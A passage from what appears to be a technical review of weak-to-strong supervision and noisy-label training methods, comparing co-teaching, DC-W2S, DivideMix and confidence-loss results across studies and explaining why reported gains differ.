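Co-teaching by box closed 79% of the gap between OWLv2 and hand labels on ACDC, 59% on BDD100K and 25% on KITTI. The KITTI figure is probably low in part because the method can remove a bad box but cannot add one that OWLv2 missed. Consistent with this, replacing a quarter of the KITTI labels with hand labels raised the score from 46.6 to 77.8, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to objects that OWLv2 had failed to label.

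Co-teaching's two networks differ only in their random starting weights. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead paired a language model, which uses each document's text, with a graph network, which uses the links between documents. Each model passes its most confident predictions to the other as labels. With three true labels per class on Cora, a network of research papers, this scored 7.9 points higher than a method in which the graph network only checks the language model's labels. The researchers call their method co-teaching, but each model's loss is measured on its own predicted label, so a small loss means only that the model is confident. The method therefore relies on the two models making different mistakes.

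In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used agreement between labellers to sort labels instead of simply discarding the doubtful ones. Several automatic labellers judged each step in a model's reasoning about how cells respond to genetic changes. The steps were divided into four groups by whether the labellers agreed on the step itself and on similar steps. The researchers drew training examples as evenly as possible from the four groups, because steps on which everyone agrees are often too easy to teach the model being trained much. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps, but the sorting cannot detect an error that all the labellers share.

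No published study seems to have used DivideMix to train a stronger student on a weak supervisor's labels. The selective method of Lang and colleagues is similar in that it divides the data and replaces the doubtful labels, but it divides the data using true labels from another task, while DivideMix uses the training loss.

### Why the results differ

Model size can explain why EleutherAI found a much smaller benefit from the confidence loss than OpenAI did with GPT-4, but the task and the supervisor's accuracy on it also matter. Lang and colleagues found that, with the same student and supervisor, the loss raised PGR by 15 points on SciQ and lowered it by 15 on BoolQ. The supervisor, GPT-2, was right on only 65% of the BoolQ questions, and the student trained on its labels was barely more accurate (66%), so it had few correct disagreements for the loss to preserve. When the supervisor was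 Qwen-1.8B, which was right on 79%, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ by 15 points.

The tests used different settings, which makes these causes harder to separate. Lang and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's released code, which raises α differently from the paper. EleutherAI used α = 0.5 and a threshold based on recent predictions, while Yao and colleagues used α = 0.2. None of these tests combined the weight of 0.75 with a student as large as GPT-4.

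The disagreement about selecting examples is easier to explain. Selection helped little when it relied only on the supervisor's confidence or on a probe trained on the weak labels, because the supervisor can be confident in wrong labels and the probe can learn to reproduce them. It worked much better when it used a network that had been trained on true labels from a related task to recognize right answers. Such labels are a reasonable requirement if people can still check easier problems of the same kind, but the P(IK) result on maths shows that what a model learns from easy problems may not carry over to hard ones.
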